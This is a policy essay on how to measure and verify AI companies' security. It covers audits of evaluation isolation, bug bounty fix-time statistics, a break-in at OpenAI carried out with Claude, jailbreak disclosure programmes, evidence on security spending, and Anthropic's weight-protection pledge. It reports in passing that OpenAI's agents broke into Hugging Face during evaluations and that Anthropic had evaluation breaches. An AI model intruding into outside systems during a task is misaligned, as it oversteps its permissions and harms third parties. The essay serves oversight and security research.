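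A company could publish the share of its evaluation runs that it monitored live and the share whose isolation someone had verified beforehand. It could also test its evaluations the way a red team tests security, by occasionally staging a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty and recording how long they take to stop it.

### Who could verify them

An outside red team knows when its attack began, so it can confirm how long the defenders took. Victims also have independent records. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same incident partly by comparing the stolen credentials each had found. However, people should be able to check a company's figures before there is a victim.

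Researchers working inside the company could check much more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about finding unknown problems, but verifying a published figure takes much less work. If 10% of a company's claimed repairs didn't hold, retesting 30 repairs chosen at random would find at least one failure about 96% of the time. METR mostly studies how models behave, so it might need network security specialists to do the retesting.

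The investigators would also need a complete list of cases to sample from. METR wants AI companies to systematically log cases in which agents act against their developers' intentions and to let independent investigators examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The terms of access can limit what an outsider can confirm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have caught an incident that it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

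OpenAI gave outsiders more direct access, but only briefly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work by three people on OpenAI's premises. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the alert of 19 July, so they were not asked to examine how long OpenAI took to notice. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four breaches is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information.

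## Bug bounties and how fast reports are fixed

A company chooses its penetration testers and red team, but it can't choose who reports flaws through an open bug bounty, and those people keep their own record of the dates. Figures on speed are still easy to misread because "response time" can refer to several periods.

### From the first report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that one customer of an AI company can read another customer's chats. She reports this through the company's bug bounty program, which a specialist platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne may run. All the times in the table are counted from when she submits the report.

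| Clock | Stops when | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| First response | A person replies on the company's behalf | Day 1 |
| Triage | The company confirms or rejects the flaw and rates its severity | Day 3 |
| Containment | Nobody can use the flaw, even if the company had to switch something off | Day 4 |
| Fix | A working repair is in place | Day 20 |
| Payment | The researcher receives her reward | Day 35 |
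| Disclosure | The company agrees that she can publish | Day 90 |

An automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count as the first response to a report. In May 2025, a user sent OpenAI an encrypted report of what looked like a leak of someone else's data. He got an automatic acknowledgement but still had no human reply when he wrote again on 10 June. He published a warning on 15 July. OpenAI later explained that there had been no leak and that the model had received an empty recording and invented some text. An early reply from a person might have prevented the false alarm.

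The time a company takes to triage a report is easily confused with the time it takes to fix the flaw. In April 2023, soon after OpenAI launched its bounty, Fortune (2023) reported that the company took two hours on average to confirm or reject a report. That figure does not measure how long repairs took. The programme was also so new that a report needing a month of investigation could not yet have affected the average.

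The published figure also depends on whether a company measures time to containment or time to repair. In the example, the company protects its customers on day 4 by switching off the faulty feature, but doesn't repair it until day 20. Two companies that did the same work could therefore publish figures of 4 days and 20 days.

Delays in payment and in permission to publish mostly affect researchers, who may stop sending reports if either takes too long. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI told researchers to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report.

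### How averages hide unfixed flaws

Suppose company A receives 25 reports, fixes 10 of them in a day and still has the other 15 open after 90 days. Company B also receives 25 reports and fixes each of them in ten days. If both companies calculate their median from closed reports only, A looks ten times faster:

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix, closed reports only | 1 day | 10 days |
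| Median time to fix, all reports | More than 90 days | 10 days |
| Mean time to fix, all reports | At least 54 days | 10 days |
| Share of all reports fixed within 10 days | 40% | 100% |
| Reports still open after 90 days | 15 | 0 |

The median fix time for all 25 reports is the time the company takes for the 13th-fastest fix. Company A has fixed only 10, so its median is not yet known, but it must be more than 90 days.

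Real reports arrive throughout the year, and it would be unfair to count one that arrived yesterday as a failure. The simplest solution is to look only at reports that are at least 90 days old and publish the share that the company fixed within 90 days. This ignores all the newer reports, however. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, makes use of each open report for as long as it has been open:

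share still open after t days = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every age i up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of reports fixed at age i, and nᵢ is the number that reached that age without a fix. Suppose a company received ten reports 100 days ago and another ten 20 days ago. It fixed four from each group on their tenth day, and three more of the older ones on their sixtieth day. After ten days, 12 of the 20 were open, or 60%. Only the six older reports still open reached day 60, and the company fixed half of them then, so the estimated share still open after 60 days is 60% × 50%, or 30%. Leaving out open reports would give 0%, and counting every open report as unfixed after 60 days would give 45%. The estimate assumes that the company will treat its newer reports like its older ones, which may be wrong if it has just gained or lost engineers.

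The figures also need to be broken down by severity, which could reverse the comparison between A and B. If A's ten quick repairs all fixed flaws that exposed the model weights, and the other 15 reports were about trivial faults, A was arguably right to concentrate on the dangerous ones, while B would have left its most dangerous flaws open for ten days. But if A fixed the trivial faults first, its one-day median would be misleading.

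A company may receive only two or three critical reports a year, too few for a meaningful average fix time. It could instead list how long each one took to fix, such as 1, 4 and 60 days. It should also publish how many reports it rejected and why.

### The Hacktron case

Three researchers at Hacktron, a company that uses AI to test software, describe one serious report in unusual detail in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They say they combined two flaws to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. One flaw was in the forum software that another company, Discourse, hosts for OpenAI, and the other was in OpenAI's own sign-in system. Through an employee's account, they reached OpenAI's private code repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They used Anthropic's Claude models for the work.

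| Time in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gained control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They sent a report to OpenAI's bounty programme |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They reached employee accounts, proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's code as proof, updated their report and stopped testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the problem |
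| 1 September | OpenAI paid $6,500 and marked the report as resolved |
| 13 September | The researchers published their account |

The researchers say the fix took roughly 14 hours. Their timeline shows it came about 13 to 15 hours after the first report, or a little over 7 hours after they finished testing, when OpenAI had their full evidence. Payment took 38 days and publication took 50 days. The timeline lists no reply from OpenAI before the one confirming the fix, so it doesn't give a separate time to first response.

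This was a fast response, especially for a Saturday. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* also reported that OpenAI responded promptly. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that both problems were resolved, and that it had narrowed what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and revoked the affected ones, according to Mint's reprint of the Journal's article, *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. The 14-hour figure comes from the researchers. They had some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because they hoped for access to its more capable cyber models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

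OpenAI might have taken much longer to act on a less dramatic report from a stranger. The researchers had proof from inside an employee's account, and they also contacted friends at OpenAI directly. OpenAI had discovered only days earlier that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its security staff were probably on high alert.

Discourse told the Journal that it fixed its flaw on 25 July, the day it received the report, but rootxharsh and colleagues say that a fix was ready on 27 July. Both dates could be right if Discourse first protected the forums it hosts and later finished a fix for everyone else.

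The case also shows how a bounty's scope can exclude an important route into a company. CBS News described the break-in as bounty work, but OpenAI said in a comment on the award that its programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the $6,500 was for the flaw on its own side. The 2024 rules, which a criminal would ignore, allowed testing only of systems in scope, so a researcher who followed them would have had to stop before showing that the two flaws worked together.

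OpenAI had a reasonable motive for the exclusion, since it can't simply invite strangers to attack another company's servers. But it could ask Discourse to join a test, or give researchers an isolated copy of the forum. The small reward therefore doesn't reliably show how serious the flaw was.

The researchers' access suggests a serious weakness. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its model weights. The researchers say they stopped when they realised they could read sensitive data, and OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes. The researchers could also have reached email and Slack messages if employees had connected those services to their accounts.

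Trent (2026) argues in the blog post *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that a competent security programme should have prevented the breach. A fix for the underlying flaw in the forum software had existed since the previous year but had not reached the version OpenAI's forum was using. Claude's help doesn't explain why a forum login gave access to an employee's other accounts.

Three people working for three days is a smaller operation than the one in RAND's SL2, where a capable professional works for several weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the team was highly skilled, had begun studying frontier AI companies months earlier, and had a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for qualified security specialists. Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that the hack would have taken him two to three months without Claude, but might now take him less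 than a day with newer models. According to Mint, the security firm ThreatDown found criminals selling access to similar accounts for as little as $800.

OpenAI could repair the flaw quickly despite its weak defences because the time to fix is counted only from when somebody reports a flaw. A spy who had found the same route in June would not have reported it. A company could give a fuller record by also publishing how long a flaw had existed and whether its logs contained evidence of anyone else using it.

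The repair also dealt with only one route. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that after this break-in and the Hugging Face attack, the company put a quarter of its production engineers on defence. He said they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them.

### What current programmes cover

OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Typical payments are much smaller. Shortly after OpenAI launched a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, DIGIT reported that the security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws and paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. The average was $1,287.50 in April 2023, when researchers had found 14 flaws. That early average was a poor guide to what most people received, because one payment of $6,500 would account for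 more than a third of the total if OpenAI paid for all 14.

A low average bounty could mean that a company is stingy, or that researchers have already found most of the serious flaws. The number of rewarded flaws could be high because the company's software has many flaws or because many good researchers are looking for them.

The programmes differ most in how they treat jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the channels open to researchers in August 2026. The table combines its findings with details from the companies and the press.

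| Channel | Do jailbreaks count? | Reward and access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | No | Paid, for other kinds of misuse and abuse |
| OpenAI's biological-risk campaigns | Yes | Up to $25,000 in 2025; by application, with a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Yes | Paid; by application, with a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Yes, for Claude Fable 5 | Unpaid; open to anyone, without a secrecy agreement |
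| Google DeepMind's and Meta's disclosure programmes | No | Closed to jailbreak reports |
| SpaceXAI's bounty | No | Sends model problems to an email address |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of some problems with model behaviour, including answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and reports of ways to evade account bans. According to DIGIT, OpenAI will consider other flaws that could directly harm users if the report includes clear guidance on how to fix them. That condition suits ordinary software better than a model, because a researcher can easily show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers without knowing how to retrain it.

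The paid jailbreak campaigns are narrow and often short. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Researchers had three weeks to apply. This is a good way to test one safeguard intensively for a short time, but it gives no help to someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak six months later.

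Researchers also need to know whether a company might take legal action against them. The 2024 version of OpenAI's security rules authorised testing that complied with its policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such protection may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because trying to produce harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies and many disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks. The Hacktron team faced similar uncertainty when it tested a forum outside the bounty's scope. OpenAI thanked and paid the team, but another researcher couldn't safely assume the same treatment.

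### The February 2024 test and what has changed

Several AI companies promised governments years ago that they would accept reports of problems with their models. In the United States, they committed to bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour. The UK government asked for clear public procedures for reporting flaws in models, and for legal protection for security researchers.

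In February 2024, an independent researcher read the companies' procedures and sent them test reports to check whether they were keeping these promises. Google and NVIDIA scored the full 20 points, Google DeepMind 18, Anthropic 13, Cohere 12, Adobe and Amazon 6 each, and IBM 5. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes. A company could have scored 17, enough for a place in the top five, just by listing an email address and answering the messages.

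The companies did much better on ordinary security flaws than on flaws in their models, and those that combined the procedures for reporting the two scored higher. A perfect score showed only that a researcher could reach someone at the company, not that the company would fix the flaw. Most of the companies did not meet this low standard.

Since then, OpenAI has added its Safety Bug Bounty, and OpenAI and Anthropic have run paid programmes for jailbreaks. Google now excludes jailbreaks, although the researcher praised it in 2024 for paying for flaws in models. This is not necessarily a reversal, because the exercise's definition of model flaws included privacy attacks and poisoned training data, and Google could have paid for some of those without covering jailbreaks.

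Policies across the wider industry are also inconsistent. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a conference poster, divides the policies of 264 companies that sell AI into three groups. Some explicitly welcome reports of AI flaws, some don't mention them, and others exclude them or provide no way to report anything. A policy that doesn't mention AI flaws may discourage researchers almost as much as one that excludes them, because researchers can't tell whether testing is allowed. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also cites a case where even major providers were slow to respond to a report of a flaw in language-processing systems.

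*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) warned that many people never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. It proposed a standard report form, legal wording to protect good-faith research, bounties for AI flaws, and a central organisation to pass reports to every affected company. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI. The tool sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988, but it will help only if AI companies act on the reports they receive.

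### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. When the article appeared in August 2026, he had received only an automated response. If SpaceXAI calculated its average response time only from the reports it answered, the figure would exclude his.

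They also object to the secrecy terms of the programmes that do accept jailbreaks. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, while Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent. The need to keep unfixed jailbreaks from criminals justifies delaying disclosure, and perhaps keeping the exact prompts and dangerous answers secret permanently, but it is a weak reason to stop researchers from saying, once a jailbreak is fixed, that it existed and how long the company took to fix it.

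The terms could also leave other companies exposed, because the same jailbreak may work on several developers' models and the agreements don't clearly allow the person who found it to warn the other developers. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

Google has said that it treats jailbreaks differently from other flaws because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, saying that problems with models were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples.

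The companies have a point about repair, because blocking one jailbreak might achieve little. One of the two writers helped to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. But this doesn't explain why a company can't accept detailed reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they couldn't describe the method behind it. It would cost Google very little to provide an address and have a person read the messages.

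Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a danger could help people who later sue them. Legal scholars warned of this incentive in 2024, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular unanswered email. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers, so he has a professional interest in how companies treat outside testers. He also has more experience of the problem than most critics. According to the article, companies listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how severe its findings are and don't guarantee they will act on them.

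Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme shows that a more open arrangement is possible. Anyone can send a report without signing a secrecy agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's cyber abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why this programme is so much more open than the one for biological and chemical weapons. If they are right, the programme is weak evidence of Anthropic's own commitment to safety, though it is still useful to researchers.

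Anthropic has also published a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar public criteria for other dangers, because each company now grades the reports it receives and has a reason to play down embarrassing ones. They propose that an independent organisation eventually grade the reports and publish how long fixes take for each model.

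That organisation would first have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Blocking only the exact prompt in the report would be too easy a standard, but requiring that no similar prompt ever work would mean almost nothing counted as fixed. A practical test would be to write 100 variations of the reported jailbreak and try them before and after the fix. If 80 worked before and 3 worked afterwards, the company has made real progress. Someone outside the company should write the variations, and the company should publish both numbers with the date.

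## Whether these measures predict real breaches

No published study appears to have tested whether AI companies that put more effort into security have fewer breaches. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, ordinary businesses and insurers. In simple comparisons, organisations that invest more in security often have more breaches. Studies that account for when an organisation invested, or how attractive it was to attackers, have more encouraging results, but they mostly measure specific precautions rather than staffing or budgets.

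### Two studies of American hospitals

Hospitals are useful to study because US law makes them disclose breaches and because detailed records exist of the security technology they buy. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, modeled how investments made before a breach and investments made in response to one each affected a hospital's risk of a security failure over time. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data*. Hospitals that invested proactively had lower failure rates than those that invested after a breach, and got more protection for their money.

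Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investments helped less when outside pressure prompted them. A measure that predicts fewer breaches when companies adopt it voluntarily may therefore become a weaker predictor once regulators require it. But hospitals that invest voluntarily may also be better run in other ways, such as training new staff properly, so the finding doesn't prove that voluntary spending itself works better.

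A larger study had a more discouraging result. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) matched more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital had adopted. Across all the hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period. That would raise a 2% chance of a breach to about 2.8%.

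Angst and colleagues explained this by distinguishing substantive from symbolic adoption. Substantive adoption means building a technology into daily work, while symbolic adoption means adopting it mainly to look responsible. Nobody can observe this difference directly, so the researchers used a model that sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In 2005 the two groups had almost the same predicted risk. By 2013 the predicted risk was about 38 percentage points higher in the group they called symbolic.

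The model used the breaches to form the groups, so finding that one group had many more breaches is partly circular. The evidence that the groups reflect symbolic and substantive adoption comes from the hospitals' other characteristics. For-profit, smaller and older hospitals were more likely to be in the high-risk group, as the researchers had predicted, but teaching hospitals were less likely to be, contrary to their prediction.

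Angst and colleagues also claim that security investments prevented breaches among substantive adopters, but their figures don't clearly show that buying more technology reduced breaches in either group. Among substantive adopters, hospitals with more technologies started with a higher risk of a breach, and the study found no clear change in that relationship over the following years. Among symbolic adopters, the risk grew faster at hospitals with more technologies.

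### Why spending and breaches can rise together

It would be a mistake to conclude that security technology makes hospitals less safe. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, show how simple statistics can make even installing software updates look harmful. Because researchers can't observe security directly, they recommend inferring it from several indicators and accounting for how many attackers an organisation faces and how exposed it is. Studies that do this find that security matters a good deal. A simple comparison can go wrong in three main ways.

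**Attractive targets spend more.** A company with valuable secrets attracts more attackers and has more reason to pay for protection. Suppose there are 200 companies, half of them attractive to attackers:

| | High spenders breached | Low spenders breached |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attractive targets | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 100 unattractive targets | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 companies | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

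High security spending goes with a lower risk of breach among both attractive and less attractive targets, but high spenders have more breaches overall because most of them are attractive targets. An AI company that had just built the world's best model could have both the largest security team in the industry and the most breaches.

Digital technology gives attackers more ways in. Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, studied 8,377 Canadian businesses using 2021 surveys. They concluded that quickly adopting tools such as cloud services and AI can make a business more efficient but also exposes it to more threats, particularly if it is large.

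Breaches cause companies to spend more on security. Suppose 100 identical companies each have five security staff and a 20% chance of a breach in any year. In the first year, 20 are breached, and each responds by hiring five more people, which halves its future risk. A researcher who surveys the companies that December will find that all 20 companies with ten security staff were breached that year and none of the 80 with five were, so larger teams will look useless or even harmful. In the second year, though, attackers breach about 2 of the 20 companies with larger teams (10%) and 16 of the other 80 (20%).

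The researcher could avoid this mistake by counting staff in January and breaches over the following twelve months. Even then, the reason for the hiring matters. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) applies the distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption to security staff that firms hire after a breach. In a symbolic case, a company might hire a well-known security chief to reassure customers but give the chief little power to change anything.

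**Better teams detect more intrusions.** Suppose intruders get into company A five times in a year and company B ten times. A's large team notices four of these intrusions, while B's small team notices two. If both companies report every intrusion they know of, A will report twice as many as B despite having had half as many. Similarly, Anthropic's known total rose from zero to four breaches because it searched its old evaluation records.

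Researchers can't count intrusions that nobody noticed, so this problem is harder to fix than the other two, which they can address by recording when a company hired its staff and by comparing companies of similar size. Instead, they have to look for outcomes that a victim is unlikely to miss, such as a ransom demand, or that someone else records, such as stolen data offered for sale.

### Separating cause from effect

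The best attempt to deal with the problem of timing is Gandal, Moore and colleagues' *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which used an official survey of businesses in Israel. The survey asked which of 20 security measures each business had adopted and whether it had had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Of the 993 businesses studied, 46% had handled one. A simple comparison again suggested that businesses with more security measures had more incidents.

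Gandal and colleagues then looked for something that made businesses adopt more measures before the attacks. Israel's cyber agency had published security guidance in June 2017, at least two years before the period the survey asked about. All 993 businesses knew of the guidance, but only 384 said they had fully implemented it. They averaged 15.8 measures, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49% of the rest.

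Businesses that followed the guidance had, on average, 1.1 more measures in place and were 7 percentage points less likely to have an incident, so each additional measure would reduce the chance of an incident by a little over 6 points. This is a simplified version of the instrumental variable method. The researchers' full calculation also adjusted for factors that attract attackers, such as a business's size and its use of cloud services.

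For the most exposed businesses, which were large and relied heavily on online sales and cloud services, adopting six basic measures reduced the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six included two-factor login, up-to-date software and encryption. Among large businesses that used cloud services, having 18 of the 20 measures instead of 13 reduced the estimated chance of an incident from 81% to 58%.

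The calculation is right only if following the guidance affected incidents solely through the measures the survey counted, which is doubtful. Gandal and colleagues take full implementation as a sign that a business was vigilant, and a vigilant business probably does other useful things, such as checking its backups or questioning strange invoices. The calculation would wrongly attribute the benefits of those habits to the counted measures. "Incidents" also included failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the businesses that had an incident said it had harmed them. The study is good evidence that careful businesses have less trouble, but weaker evidence of how much each precaution contributes.

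Certificates have less support. Gandal and colleagues cite research on Norwegian electricity-grid operators that found ISO 27001 had mixed effects on the operators' technical security. OpenAI lists this management certificate for its products.

### What insurers have learned from claims

Insurers know which of their customers lost money, and they often know something about those customers' defences. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. The insurance broker Marsh, for example, compared customers' questionnaires with their later claims. In the table, a higher number means a larger reduction in claims among organisations that had the measure:

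| Security measure | Marsh's score |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off services that nobody needs | 5.58 |
| Tight control of accounts with special powers | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training for staff | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| A second login factor | 1.44 |

The low score for a second login factor is surprising because a Microsoft study in the same review found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Incomplete coverage could explain the difference. A company that has a second factor on 990 of its 1,000 accounts can truthfully say it uses one, but an attacker needs to break into only one of the other ten. The review concludes that how an organisation implements a security measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure at all.

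How quickly an organisation installed patches for known software flaws was consistently among the best predictors of trouble. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one. This gives some support to using time to fix as a measure of an AI company's security, although installing someone else's patch is easier than working out how to fix a flaw in your own system.

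There is less evidence for the other measures. The review describes no results for the size of a security team, penetration tests or bug bounties. It does cover an IBM study that linked some staffing decisions to cheaper breaches. Of 26 factors, having an incident response team ranked fifth and appointing a chief information security officer ranked eighteenth. Those rankings concern the cost of breaches that happened and don't show that either decision prevented one.

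Company size often predicts security incidents better than any of these measures. One insurance study found that revenue was the best predictor of whether a company would make a claim. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and websites they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A ranking of companies by number of incidents could therefore mostly reflect their size.

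Most of these studies compare organisations that have a measure with organisations that don't, and few were designed to show cause and effect. Marsh tested each measure separately, so the apparent benefit of hardening may come from other good habits of the companies that do it. None of the industry studies went through ordinary academic peer review, and some came from companies evaluating their own products.

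Insurance claims are also a poor guide to the theft of model weights. A company notices when criminals lock its computers and demand money, but it may not notice when a spy copies a file and leaves the original in place, and it can't claim for a theft it doesn't know about. Businesses also report few thefts of this kind. Jasiak and colleagues found that 37% of Canadian businesses that had an incident reported attempts to steal money or demand a ransom, while fewer than 10% reported attempts to steal or manipulate intellectual property or business data.

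### The record of AI companies

The table lists some of the known leaks and intrusions at AI companies, along with what is now known about each company's security effort at about the same time. The details of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases come from *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a policy essay that relies on press reports for some of them.

| Date | What happened | Known security effort |
|---|---|---|
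| 2023 | A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology | OpenAI launched its bug bounty that April and took two hours on average to assess a report |
| January 2025 | Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet | Very little |
| March 2026 | A wrongly configured content system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it | Security staff made up 5.2% of employees in May 2025, within Anthropic's own 5–10% range |
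| March 2026 | Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code | As above |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched it to selected partners | Anthropic was starting to move about 150 engineers to security and related work |

None of these cases is known to have involved stolen model weights. The record should also include the Hacktron team's break-in at OpenAI and the July 2026 evaluation incidents, although the companies' own models carried out the July intrusions.

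The published measures would have given little warning. How quickly OpenAI assessed bounty reports didn't measure how well it protected its internal messages, and the public did not learn of the intrusion into those messages until 2024. Anthropic had reported its staffing and its long list of controls less than a year before it had three lapses in two months. Two were publishing mistakes, which don't require an attacker. In the third, outsiders used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, so a test of Anthropic's own network might not have covered the weakness.

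The order of events in 2026 also fits the pattern of breaches causing spending. Anthropic began moving engineers in early April, just after the two leaks in March. It gave other reasons, including its growing use of AI agents, and the leaks may have had nothing to do with the move. But a comparison of companies at the end of April would have shown an unusually large security effort at the company with the most recent lapses.

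*Closing the AI Security Gap* concludes that the Anthropic cases demonstrate low baseline security. That is a fair criticism of the company's everyday care with documents, code and contractors, but the cases are weaker evidence about the protection of the weights, which a company can keep on much better-guarded systems than its website. The same essay estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, RAND's level for stopping organised criminals and insiders. This is higher than the FAR.AI speaker's guess that most were just finishing SL2.

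### Why so few cases cannot rank companies

In the table, Anthropic has three incidents and OpenAI has one. If the two companies were equally prone to incidents, four incidents would still split 3–1 or 4–0, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. The difference is therefore no evidence that Anthropic is less secure. If one company were twice as prone to incidents as another, an observer would need about 70 incidents between them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

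A clean record is also hard to interpret. A company that averages one serious incident a year has a 5% chance of going three years without one, so among several such companies, one might well have a clean record by luck. A company with a clean record might equally have missed an incident or chosen not to disclose one.

The incidents also differ too much for a simple count to be meaningful. Exposed chats harm users, while exposed application code mainly harms the company and may help attackers find flaws. One theft of a dangerous model's weights could matter more than all the incidents in the table combined. An observer could score each incident by severity, but the ranking would then depend largely on how they chose the scores.

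Individual cases are more useful for checking particular claims. If a company says that only approved people can use an unreleased model, and an unauthorised group gains access, then its controls have failed at least once. Investigators can then find out how the group got in, how long it had access and whether the company had been warned about that route.

### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

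People who agree that a company has worked hard on security can still disagree about whether it has done enough. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to protect its model weights from attackers including corporate espionage teams. But from 14 May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. His argument has four steps:

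1. Anthropic sends copies of its weights to many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so that customers can use Claude there.
2. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved it, the company's own espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
4. Such a team is a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to resist.

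Habryka's concern was whether the policy could be taken as written. He thought a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He did not call Anthropic's decision reckless, and said he was unsure whether better security there would be good for the world.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for its partners. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the 14 May change addressed the concern.

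Another commenter writing for Anthropic made that argument in more detail. Citing a definition of insider threats by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, they said "insiders" can include people at partner companies who have authorised access to the weights, so the promise didn't cover the theft that Habryka described. They also said that the main worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that defending against a hostile cloud company would do little to reduce that risk.

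Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, and a reader would naturally take "insiders" to mean the same people. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The Anthropic commenter doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. But the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights, a much broader category, and the commenter said they were unsure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

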